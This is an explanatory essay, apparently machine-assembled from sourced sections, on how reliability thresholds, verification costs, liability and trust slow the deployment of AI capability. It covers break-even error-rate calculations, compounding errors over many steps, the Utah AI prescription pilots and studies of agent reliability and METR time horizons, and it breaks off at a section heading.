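# Reliability thresholds, verification costs and trust as brakes on deploying new AI capability

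## Why a working capability may go unused

The people responsible for a task may have any of four reasons not to hand it to an artificial intelligence (AI) system, even one that usually gets the task right and costs less than a person. The system may make more errors than the task allows, or checking its output may cost too much. Someone may be sued if the work goes wrong, or the system may be too new for anyone to know how far to rely on it. These brakes also affect how quickly advanced AI will change economies and daily life, and whether the change will be gradual or sudden.

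### What a system can do and what people let it do

*Capability* is what a system can do at least some of the time under test conditions. Developers usually report it as a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. *Reliability* is how consistently, predictably and harmlessly the system performs over repeated and varied use. Systems with the same score can differ greatly in reliability. Suppose two systems each get 90 of 100 insurance claims right. The first always fails on the ten handwritten claims, so the insurer can send handwritten claims to a clerk and safely let the system handle the rest alone. The second fails on a different ten at each attempt, without warning, so the insurer cannot sort the claims in advance or safely let the system work alone.

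In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) study AI agents, systems that take actions such as editing files or issuing refunds. Drawing on aviation, nuclear power and similar fields, they divide reliability into four parts: whether the system does the same thing when asked twice, whether it still works when the wording or surroundings change, whether users can tell from its stated confidence when it is likely to fail, and how much damage its failures cause. They treat all four as independent of raw capability, so a strong system can be erratic and a weaker one can be dependable within a narrow range.

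*Deployment* is putting a capability to real use, as distinct from building it or releasing it. A company can release a model to the public in an afternoon, but people start using it task by task, as they rearrange their work. *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, emphasizes this distinction. It cites a study in which 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but mostly so seldom that it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours. Those figures are old now, but they show that people can have a tool and still do little of their work with it.

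*Delegation* is letting a system carry out a task, with more or less human checking. The amount of checking greatly affects how much harm mistakes do. If an assistant is right on 90% of tasks, a programmer who asks it for a hundred small pieces of code can read each one before using it, keep the ninety that work, and repair or discard the rest. The mistakes waste some reading time and cause some irritation. If the same system has authority to issue refunds and nobody reads its decisions, ten customers in every hundred get the wrong answer. The firm finds out which ten when they complain, after any money has been paid, and customers who were overpaid may not complain.

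Rabanser and colleagues write that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. They think coding assistants are widely used despite being far from perfectly reliable because a person reviews the output before it takes effect. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan call this a reliability "discount" in *New Paper*, a companion essay for general readers. They think agents doing high-stakes work unattended would have to be right between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time before unreliability stopped being an issue. At a thousand decisions a day, 90% reliability means a hundred mistakes daily, 99.9% means one, and 99.999% means one every hundred days.

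A supervised assistant loses much of its appeal if the reviewer misses its bad outputs, or if catching them takes as much effort as doing the task from scratch.

### The steps of delegation

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment, and a later scale, the SAE levels of driving automation, is now the basis for regulating self-driving cars. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels for AI agents, named for the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. It illustrates them with one agent asked for a report on the economic effects of generative AI. At the operator level, the user runs the research and the agent suggests search terms. At the observer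 level, the agent delivers a finished report, and the user can only read the agent's activity log or switch the agent off.

Feng and colleagues' main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. The model and its tools are the same at every level of autonomy. Developers can require a very capable agent to ask before each action, or let a less capable one run unsupervised on simple work.

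A coarser scale, based on when a person checks the system's work, is enough to show when errors take effect. With *advice*, the system recommends, and a person decides and acts. With *action after approval*, the system prepares an action, such as a payment or a prescription, and waits for a person to release it. With *action reviewed afterwards*, the system acts at once and a person reviews the results later, which can correct some mistakes but not prevent them. With *unattended action*, nobody checks each case, though somebody may inspect a sample.

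Utah offers an unusually well-documented case of software on these steps. US state and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals. But, as Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reported for the Associated Press, Utah has a "regulatory sandbox" in which officials can waive laws for AI companies, and in January 2026 a chatbot called Doctronic began handling prescription refills there. It can only renew what a clinician has already prescribed, and controlled substances are off limits. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases:

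- For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every renewal after the fact.
- From then on, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month.

At every stage, the software asks about side effects, looks for drug interactions and passes doubtful cases to a doctor, but the doctor's oversight changes. At first, a doctor approves the software's actions before it takes them. Later, a doctor reviews them afterwards, and in the last stage the software acts almost unattended.

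Progress through the steps has been slow. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reports that about three months after the launch a practitioner still had to authorise every request, although the office had received no report of a serious safety incident. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot was still in its first phase after five months. Over that period, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The sample is small, and Doctronic's own physicians supplied the data. Disagreement does not necessarily mean harm, and Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at most in the cases it had analysed for the state by the time of the status page. Even so, a 9% disagreement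 rate matters more if the doctor reviews prescriptions a week after they reach the pharmacy rather than beforehand, because patients may already have the medicine.

A newer Utah pilot sets explicit conditions for reducing physician review. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes Nolla Health software that issues first prescriptions for acne. Two physicians approve each prescription for the first 100 patients, then one physician reviews every case afterwards for up to 500 patients, then physicians check a 10% sample each month. To advance a stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. Doctronic's 91% would not meet the agreement requirement, if the two companies measure agreement in the same way.

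Many businesses seem to keep their agents on the lowest step of delegation. According to PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026), every wholesale firm, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms limit AI agents to looking things up. Firms can also start to delegate less. Plumb's *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (2026) covers organisations that already run autonomous agents. The share that let some changes to live software go through on automated checks alone, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August. A drop that large between two monthly waves of a trade publication's survey deserves some suspicion, and the figure combines current practice with plans.

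### The argument

The case for thinking that these brakes will slow AI down has four premises.

1. Many tasks tolerate only a low error rate.
2. Reliability improves more slowly than capability.
3. Checking work does not become cheap as fast as producing it does.
4. Law and trust adjust at human speed.

The conclusion is that new capability enters use later, and more gradually, than it appears in laboratories.

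The first premise is that tasks differ in how many errors are acceptable, whoever performs them. Someone brainstorming names for a shop can put up with nineteen bad suggestions for one good one, but a pharmacy cannot operate with that error rate.

The second premise is an empirical claim about AI, supported mainly by Rabanser and colleagues' finding that two years of new models brought large gains in accuracy but only small gains in reliability. Narayanan and Kapoor call this a "capability-reliability gap" and suggest that it arises because AI cannot practice freely where mistakes do harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but their developers can expand that practice only as fast as safety allows, which has taken more than two decades. Mistakes in booking travel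 or answering customers are less serious than mistakes in driving, but they still do enough harm that developers cannot simply let an agent learn by making them.

Verification cost, the subject of the third premise, is the time, money and skill needed to find out whether an output is right. If a model drafts a contract in a minute and a lawyer needs an hour to read it, a faster model saves almost no time, and a model that drafts ten times as many contracts creates ten times as much reading. Rabanser and colleagues cite a study of more than 80,000 people by the AI developer Anthropic, in which the most common concern about AI was unreliability, including the burden of checking. A tired reviewer can approve everything unread, but the outputs then go unchecked, and Feng and colleagues worry about this kind of rubber-stamping.

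The fourth premise would hold even for a system that had become reliable enough. Trust, meaning willingness to rely on a system without checking it, grows out of a track record, which takes time to build. Nolla's first two stages must last at least four and eight weeks respectively, however well the software performs. Laws can take even longer to change. The licensing rules that Utah waived have underpinned American medicine for over a century. Perrone reports that eleven members of the state's medical licensing board learned of the Doctronic pilot from the news and wrote to ask for a halt. Organisations also have to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor point to electrification, where productivity gains took nearly forty years to appear after Edison's first central power station because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers.

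The first two premises explain why a capable system may be unfit to work unattended. The third rules out the obvious solution of having a person work alongside it. The fourth explains why there is still a delay after the technical problem is solved.

Delays make the use of AI more gradual only if they differ from task to task, with a short delay for shop names, for example, and a long one for prescriptions. If every task had the same five-year delay, use would arrive as abruptly as capability did, only five years later.

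### Abruptly or by degrees

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages: inventing new AI methods, building products, a person or firm deciding to adopt a product, and the product spreading through society. They find a speed limit at each stage and conclude that transformative economic effects will take decades. They say this would hold even if laboratory progress were arbitrarily fast, because in their view the benefits and risks of AI come mainly from deployment.

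Prospect, a British magazine, contrasts the Princeton essay with the forecasts of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who expects AI to overtake human abilities quickly and with drastic consequences. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, agrees with them that capability outruns reliability and that safety-critical fields adopt new tools slowly, but objects that they use these points to make the impact of AI look smaller than it will be. So people can agree that the brakes exist and still disagree about their effect. The brakes might spread the arrival of AI over many years, merely postpone it, or let unused capability accumulate until verification costs fall or a law changes, at which point use would jump.

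Much practical planning depends on whether AI enters use gradually or in jumps. If it enters gradually, regulators, insurers and workers will see small failures before large ones and can adjust as they go, whereas with jumps they have to prepare with much less evidence.

Aircraft, medicines and cars all worked, at least roughly, before people trusted them for ordinary use without special supervision. If the comparison with AI is fair, it may help to know how long this gap, the safety-acceptance period, lasted in each case, and whether better machines, official tests or enough years of use ended it. Regulators came to demand proof of safety before an airliner or a drug reached the public, whereas cars were in wide use before most of their safety rules were written. It isn't clear which of these AI resembles, or whether a product that its makers replace every few months can build up a track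 record as an aircraft type or a drug does.

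## The error rate a task can tolerate

The error rate a task can tolerate depends on what an error costs, how much the system saves, and how often the person now doing the job gets it wrong. Together, these determine the *break-even error rate*, the highest error rate at which delegating the task to the system without checking its work is still better than having a person do it.

### The break-even calculation

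Suppose a person does a task at cost C_h and gets it wrong with probability e_h. An AI system does the same task at cost c_a and gets it wrong with probability e_a. Nobody checks the work, and every error costs K, which includes redoing the task, any damage, and any compensation a court awards.

On average, then, a task costs C_h + e_h × K if the person does it and c_a + e_a × K if the AI does. The AI is the better choice when its total is lower, which after rearranging means

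e_a < e_h + (C_h − c_a) / K

So the AI may err as often as the person, plus an allowance equal to the saving per task divided by the cost of an error. If the person costs $50 and errs 1% of the time, and the AI costs $1, the thresholds are:

| Cost of an error | Break-even error rate | Errors tolerated in 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 25.5% | 2,550 |
| $10,000 | 1.49% | 149 |
| $1,000,000 | 1.005% | about 100 |

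The $49 saving covers many mistakes if each costs $200, but almost none if each costs $1 million, in which case the AI has to be about as accurate as the person.

However large K becomes, the threshold never drops below e_h, because the person's errors cost K too. High stakes alone therefore justify requiring AI to be as accurate as a person, but no more accurate. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's figure of 99.9% to 99.999% for unattended high-stakes work follows from this calculation only where people already fail less than about once in a thousand tries. For other tasks, the figure needs a separate justification.

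*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) sets the accuracy required of an AI at parity with the employees now doing each task, and draws on a survey of 3,778 people about visual tasks such as inspecting vehicles. Even parity can be too expensive to reach, because each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last. The cheapest arrangement is therefore often to let the AI do part of the task and leave the rest to people. However, the parity standard looks too strict where errors cost little. A firm that loses $200 per error can accept accuracy far below parity, so the study may understate how much of this work is worth automating fully.

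Parity also requires knowing the human error rate. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) shows how much such figures can vary. The usual figure for human error on ImageNet, a standard image-labelling dataset, is 5.1%, but a second person got 12%, and the best labeller's error fell below 1.3% when dog breeds were left out. If an error costs $1 million, misjudging the human rate by one percentage point moves the threshold about two hundred times as far as the $49 saving does.

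A firm that knows its error rates better than its costs can solve for K instead. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calls this value the break-even defect cost, which is the time a tool saves per task divided by the extra errors it lets through per task. A tool that saves 18 minutes a task and lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks is worth using only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with. Studies often report speed and quality but not the cost of an error. In one experiment Lijo discusses, consultants used AI on a task chosen to be just beyond its abilities. They finished faster than colleagues without it but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right, so whether the tool helped depends on how much a wrong answer costs the client.

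### When parity is not enough

There are good reasons to demand more than parity, but they have to come from something the simple formula leaves out.

An AI's errors may be correlated. A thousand copies of one model may make the same mistake on the same day, whereas a thousand clerks make different mistakes on different days. Over 10,000 decisions, independent errors at 1% produce about 100 mistakes, and hardly ever more than 130. Perfectly correlated errors at 1% produce no mistakes 99 times in 100, and 10,000 mistakes the other time. The averages are equal, so a formula based on the average gives the same answer for both, but a firm that can pay for 130 mistakes might not survive 10,000.

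The alternative to using AI alone may also be a person using AI, rather than a person working alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) works out when AI alone outperforms both. The AI must beat an unaided person by some margin if the person has enough information that the AI lacks. If their information largely overlaps, people tend to count the same evidence twice, and the AI only has to be better than the unaided person. Suppose that in the example above a person with AI costs $40 and errs 0.5% of the time. If an error costs $1 million, the AI alone can err at most about 0.5% of the time, half the earlier limit.

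This also explains why the best level of automation in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) falls as potential harm becomes more severe, which seems to contradict the parity argument. The paper compares automation with the same AI under more human oversight, which can stop a failure before it does harm. Severity therefore counts against automation in a way it doesn't when the alternative is an equally fallible person.

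An AI's errors may cost more than a person's. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) adds penalties for reliability, compliance and reputation to the AI's direct cost. If those penalties are large enough, a person keeps the job even though the AI's direct cost is lower. For example, customers might forgive a clerk's mistake but leave over an AI's. If a human error therefore costs $10,000 and an AI error costs $20,000, the AI's break-even error rate falls from 1.49% to about 0.75%, below the human rate.

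Irreversible harm makes it worse to misjudge e_a, the AI's error rate. A firm that hands over email sorting too early can take the job back with little lost, but a hospital that hands over drug doses too early cannot undo the deaths. So when the human error rate is known from experience and the AI's is a guess, it can be worth waiting for more evidence even if the best guess favours the AI. Giving a death a very large weight doesn't change the parity result, since people make fatal errors too.

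### Errors over many steps

The tasks people delegate to agents often have many steps, any of which can fail. If each of N steps works independently with probability p, and all of them have to work, the task succeeds with probability p^N. A 20-step task with 95% reliability at each step succeeds only 36% of the time. For the task to succeed 99% of the time, each step has to work 99.95% of the time, which means one failure in 2,000 tries.

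By the same arithmetic, a small gain in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can complete. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) derives the number of steps H that a model can complete at a success rate s as H = ln(s) / ln(p), where p is its accuracy on each step. A model that is right on 99% of steps completes 69 steps half the time. At 99.9% it completes 693, so a gain of less than one percentage point lets it complete a task ten times as long.

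However, a user who needs the task to succeed 99% of the time can trust that 99.9% model with only ten steps. On these assumptions, the tasks a model completes half the time are always 69 times as long as those it completes 99% of the time. Completing a long task half the time is therefore weak evidence that a model should be left to do it unsupervised.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats p^N as only a baseline for real runs, because an agent can notice and repair a mistake. If an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time repaired four in five of its mistakes, its effective accuracy per step would be 99%, and it would complete the twenty-step task 82% of the time instead of 36%. Agents seem to be poor at repairing mistakes so far. In the 2,518 recorded runs that the paper discusses, they often failed to recover from a first mistake and rarely caught their own errors,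 though harder tasks may explain part of this. There is better evidence that mistakes lead to more mistakes, since planting wrong answers in the record of a model's earlier work makes its later work less accurate.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026) treats the assumption that errors compound independently as a useful null model rather than a confirmed law. It says long runs tend to end either fine or catastrophically derailed, and that there is no reliable way yet to predict which. Anyone setting an error limit for a long task therefore has to measure whole runs.

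One remedy, proposed in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), is to split the work into the smallest possible pieces and correct errors in each. If a model gets a step right 95% of the time, a majority vote of three independent tries is right 99.3% of the time, which raises the chance of getting all twenty steps right to 86%. But the task has to divide neatly, and the tries must not share the same mistake.

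### Tasks that affect one another

Checking every piece takes time, so a firm may prefer to let some errors compound. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models an AI "chain", a run of steps with one human check at the end. If any step fails, the whole chain has to run again, so the expected time is the human time for one attempt divided by the product of the steps' success rates.

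Suppose each attempt takes six minutes of a worker's time for instructions and checking. Three steps that each succeed 90% of the time take 20 minutes if the worker checks every step, but only about eight if the worker runs them as a chain and checks the final output. At 50% per step, separate checks take 36 minutes and the chain takes 48. The chain is faster once each step succeeds more than about 58% of the time. This threshold is very low, and it depends on Demirer and colleagues' assumption that a failure only means another attempt. If the worker misses bad output at the end, the calculation must include K again.

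The model implies that the error rate a step can tolerate depends on the steps next to it. A firm might give the AI a step that a person does better, because bringing in the person would break the chain and add another check. Usage data fit this, since AI more often performs a given kind of step where it also performs the steps next to it. The researchers used a language model to order the tasks in one of their two datasets, but AI also works on runs of consecutive steps in the other, where practitioners had documented the order.

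*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) studies a different kind of dependence, in which the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one task done badly spoils the value of all those done well. The name comes from Michael Kremer's economic model, which is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. A worker has a fixed amount of time to divide among the tasks, so when a machine takes one over, the worker has more time for the rest and does them better.

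In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a radiologist who can spend longer on difficult diagnoses because a machine does the routine triage. Even if the machine is slightly worse than the radiologist at triage, it might still improve the service as a whole, a gain that a break-even calculation for triage alone would leave out.

Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms may have to automate tasks in bundles, even when the machines improve smoothly. In an invented example, a product needs three tasks and would be worth $2,700 if all three were done perfectly. One worker does them all, and the quality of each equals the share of the day spent on it. If the worker spends a third of the day on each, the product is worth one twenty-seventh of its full value, or $100. A machine for any one task costs $500.

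At 60% machine quality, the firm does best to buy no machines. At 70%, buying one machine still loses money, because the worker has to split the day between the other two tasks and the product is worth about $470, less than the machine cost. With two machines, the worker can spend the whole day on the last task, and the product is worth $1,323, which leaves $323 after paying for the machines. A ten-point improvement in quality therefore takes the firm straight from no machines to two. If many firms crossed such a threshold together, adoption could jump.

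*Workflows and Automation* suggests another reason for bundling. Doing one task makes a worker better at related ones, so workers may keep doing tasks a machine could do until it can do the whole cluster.

### Not knowing where the system is weak

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) works out how much a user loses by not knowing where a system will fail. The paper starts from the common experience of a model answering one question perfectly and then getting a very similar one wrong.

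Gans pictures tasks as points on a line. The model knows the right answers at scattered points, with density λ, and guesses in between, so its answers are least reliable in the middle of long gaps. A user gains 1 from a perfect answer and loses more as the squared error grows. The amount of squared error that would wipe out the gain is q, which is small when stakes are high or answers are hard to check. A user who can't see the gaps has to accept or reject the tool as a whole, and should accept it only if

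q ≥ 1 / (3λ)

Within a gap, the squared error averages one-sixth of the gap's length. Long gaps cover more of the line, so more tasks fall into them, and the average task sits in a gap of length 2/λ, twice the average gap length of 1/λ. The expected error, and so the threshold, is therefore 1/(3λ), double what the average gap length would give.

Gans compares this to a bridge with alternating spans of two and eight metres, where longer spans are more dangerous. The average span is five metres, but someone walking across spends 80% of the walk on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 metres. A walker who needs spans under six metres should stay off, even though the five-metre average makes the bridge look safe. Similarly, a benchmark that gives every gap equal weight makes the model look twice as reliable as its users will find it.

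Adding knowledge everywhere shortens the gaps but leaves them just as uneven, so a better model can still fail in surprising places. Spacing the points evenly would remove the penalty for unevenness, so a developer can help these users by filling the worst gaps as well as by making the model bigger.

A user who *can* see the gaps is much better off, because they can use the AI where the expected error is below q and do something else where it isn't. The tool then has some value at any density, even well below the threshold. In Gans's equations, the sighted user gets about a third of the value of a flawless tool at the point where a blind user only breaks even. Below the threshold, a slightly better model lets the sighted user delegate a few more tasks but has no value to the blind user, who still won't use it.

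The model is very simplified, and nobody sees the gaps perfectly, but even a rough signal can help a lot. In *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026), a verifier scores the AI's answers to difficult questions, and the organisation releases only those above a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.90 and one round of answers, 13.46% of the released answers were wrong. With a cut-off of 1.00 and up to ten rounds, 1.48% were wrong. At the $50 and $1 prices used earlier, and ignoring the verifier's cost, an error rate of 13.46% is tolerable only if each error costs less than about $390. At 1.48%, that limit rises to about $10,000.

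### Rare disasters and other people's losses

Two more systems for the $50 task could both pass the break-even test despite very different accuracy. One makes a $100 mistake in every ten tasks (90% accuracy), and the other makes a $1 million mistake once in 100,000 tasks (99.999% accuracy). In both cases, mistakes cost an average of $10 a task, well below the $49 saving.

They are not equally safe, because a few hundred tasks are enough to measure frequent mistakes, while rare ones can stay hidden for years. If the true disaster rate were one in 10,000, the average loss would be $100 a task, twice the saving. Yet the system would still have a 37% chance of completing its first 10,000 tasks without a disaster. The same arithmetic applies to rare catastrophes, but nobody knows their rate. Gans's threshold has a similar limitation, since two models can have gaps with the same average and spread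 even if only one of them has a few catastrophic gaps.

The error rate a firm can tolerate also depends on whose losses are counted. If an error costs $10,000 in total but the firm bears only $500 of that, the firm's break-even error rate is 10.8%, while the rate that counts everyone's losses is 1.49%. At error rates between the two, the firm gains by delegating even though the overall result is a net loss.

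The same conflict can arise inside an organisation. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) gives an invented example of a worker who succeeds at a task 75% of the time and an AI that succeeds 65% of the time. The worker may still hand the task to the AI, because that saves effort and the employer has more to lose from failure than the worker does. Legal damages can shift some of the cost back to whoever chose to delegate.

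Even a firm that paid for all the harm might not be treating people fairly. Someone who lets an agent book their holiday can decide whether saving an hour is worth the risk of a wrong date, but a benefits claimant can't choose what risk to accept. Suppose clerks wrongly reject 100 of 10,000 claims, spread evenly across claimants. An AI wrongly rejects only 80, but all of them come from the 500 claimants with foreign paperwork. Their risk rises from 1% to 16%, while everyone else's falls to zero.

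The AI is cheaper and makes fewer errors, so it passes the break-even test whatever an error costs. The 500 can reasonably object that they are made worse off so that others can benefit. But keeping the clerks would mean about 95 wrong rejections among the other 9,500, who didn't choose that risk either. An average error rate isn't enough to decide whether to replace the clerks. If the agency knew which claims the AI handled badly, it could send those 500 to clerks, as the insurer did with handwritten ones, and expect about five wrong rejections in total.

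## How reliable current AI systems are

An agency can send difficult claims to clerks only if the AI keeps failing on the same claims and someone can identify them. Ordinary benchmark scores don't show whether either condition holds, because developers usually run each task once and report an average.

### Running the same task five times

Rabanser and colleagues tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that people usually answer correctly but that take several steps, such as browsing the web, reading files and running code. In τ-bench's airline tasks, the agent handles customer service by talking to simulated customers, changing bookings and issuing refunds. The researchers used only 26 of these 50 tasks because an earlier study had found mistakes in the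 other 24, including wrong answer keys.

They split their four parts of reliability into twelve metrics:

| Part | What the metrics measure | How the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether outcome, kinds of action, order of actions and cost stay the same | Five runs of each task with nothing changed |
| Robustness | Whether the agent still succeeds after tool faults, format changes or rewording | Disturbed runs compared with undisturbed ones |
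| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, and a Brier score that combines them | The agent rates its own confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm that does | Another model reads the record of each run |

The robustness tests deliberately caused faults, such as timeouts or server errors, in a fifth of the agent's tool calls, though a retry could succeed. The tests also changed data formats, for example by giving a departure time as 2:00 PM instead of 14:00:00. A language model rewrote each request five times in the style of a hurried user. For example, a carefully worded question about the capital of France became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?"

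Outcome consistency, which measures whether an agent succeeds or fails at the same tasks each time, matters most for delegation. A task scores (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed, and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. Suppose two agents each try five refund requests five times, and both succeed on 15 of the 25 attempts. The first always gets the same three requests right and the other two wrong, so it scores 1, the maximum. The second gets each request right three times out of five, so it scores 0.04. A firm can send the requests the first agent gets wrong to a clerk in advance, as the insurer did with handwritten claims, but it can't do this with the second agent because any request might fail.

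Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models, and newer models were not reliably better. Agents tended to take similar kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can approach a problem in more ways. The researchers turned off deliberate randomness wherever a model allowed it, so the models may be even less consistent in ordinary use.

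Calibration improved much more. A well-calibrated agent is right on 80% of the tasks where its confidence is 80%, and recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models, come closer to this than older ones. But the older models were poorly calibrated, and every agent was still badly overconfident on τ-bench.

Even perfect calibration may not help a user decide what to check. An agent that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong. Discrimination measures whether an agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. On τ-bench, discrimination improved somewhat in recent models, but for most agents, discarding the least confident answers still worked no better than discarding at random. On GAIA, discrimination stagnated, and some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors.

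Recent models also broke fewer rules, such as the requirement to verify a customer's identity, and most of the remaining breaches did little harm. Wrong charges and refunds were still the most common breaches. The researchers leave safety out of their overall score because averaging it in could hide catastrophic harm by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time.

Most agents handled tool faults and changed formats well. Rewording caused more trouble, particularly on GAIA, where several models lost considerable accuracy. An airline agent has only a few valid actions, so a slight misreading often does no harm, but an agent searching the open web may start with the wrong search and never correct it.

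Accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, but reliability improved only slightly, mainly on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. The averages somewhat overstate the stagnation because two-ninths of the overall score measures resistance to faults and format changes, and most models were already near the maximum on both. But those near-maximum scores don't explain the low consistency or poor discrimination.

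The study is small given how much people rely on it. It uses one software setup per benchmark, and other setups might give different results. It also has too few attempts to measure very high reliability. Five runs of 26 tasks make 130 attempts, and an agent with a 1% failure rate would have a 27% chance of succeeding at all of them.

### Whether enough capability makes reliability redundant

Two models with equal accuracy can differ greatly in how safely a firm can use them, as the two refund agents do, so developers have reason to work on reliability as well as accuracy. A model that always succeeded would not need this separate work, because it would also be perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but consider it practically irrelevant today. Current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve.

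The reply is convincing about current models, but the point about harder benchmarks is weak, because a harder benchmark doesn't make everyday tasks such as refund requests any harder. If models keep improving, their accuracy on refunds may approach 100% while they still fail at frontier research, and their consistency on refunds would then rise automatically. For example, an agent that succeeds 99% of the time on every task has an outcome consistency of about 0.96.

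In their companion essay, Rabanser and colleagues concede that unpredictable failures could be tolerable if accuracy were high enough. They would require 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy for high-stakes autonomous work, and they do not think language-model agents are on track to reach it.

They also consider whether reliability is improving fast enough, even if more slowly than accuracy. A straight line fitted to their earlier results for 14 models would reach 100% reliability within three years. They reject this extrapolation because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be about as hard as the last, so going from 99% to 99.9% would take about as much work as going from 90% to 99%. On that view, an agent at 90% is two equally hard steps from 99.9% and four from 99.999%. How long each step takes depends on how fast models are improving on tasks of a given difficulty.

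### Time horizons

The best-known measure of that improvement is the *time horizon*, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of the tasks a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a human expert. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours is predicted to succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. The model may finish those tasks much faster than the expert, and its time horizon is not a limit on how long it can work unattended.

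To estimate a horizon, METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long each task takes them. It runs each model on the same tasks several times and fits an S-shaped curve relating success rate to task length. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those rates.

An AI model can succeed every time on some tasks near the length of its 50% horizon and fail every time on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A firm with a repetitive job could therefore find out by trial whether GPT-5 can do it, but a firm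 whose tasks are always new would still not know which group each one belonged to.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time-horizon measure, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The 80% horizon was about five times shorter but grew at a similar rate.

By May 2026, the best models were becoming too capable for the tests. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, none of which took more than 30 hours. Even below 16 hours, the human times used for comparison were uncertain, since METR (2026) had measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

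METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time people on. A few broken tasks could also ruin the estimate, because if one task in a hundred has a faulty answer key, even a flawless model will seem to fail 1% of the time.

### Measurements since August 2026

METR has since added much longer tasks and published new results on November 20, 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete is doubling roughly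 every 3.6 months.

The models did much worse on the tasks in the update that no program can mark automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at this kind of work too, and METR rates newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it.

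AI models have also fallen short in tests on ordinary office work. The research organisation Epoch AI gave real tasks from its own work to six models, including the two that lead its general index of capabilities. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of employees.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons that OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work with METR-style horizons extrapolated from the same models' benchmark scores. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from the extrapolation, since Naam did not use METR's own measurements. But a gap of more than thirtyfold is hard to explain by extrapolation alone, and OpenAI reports that its models do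 worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original tasks.

### From half the time to 99 times in 100

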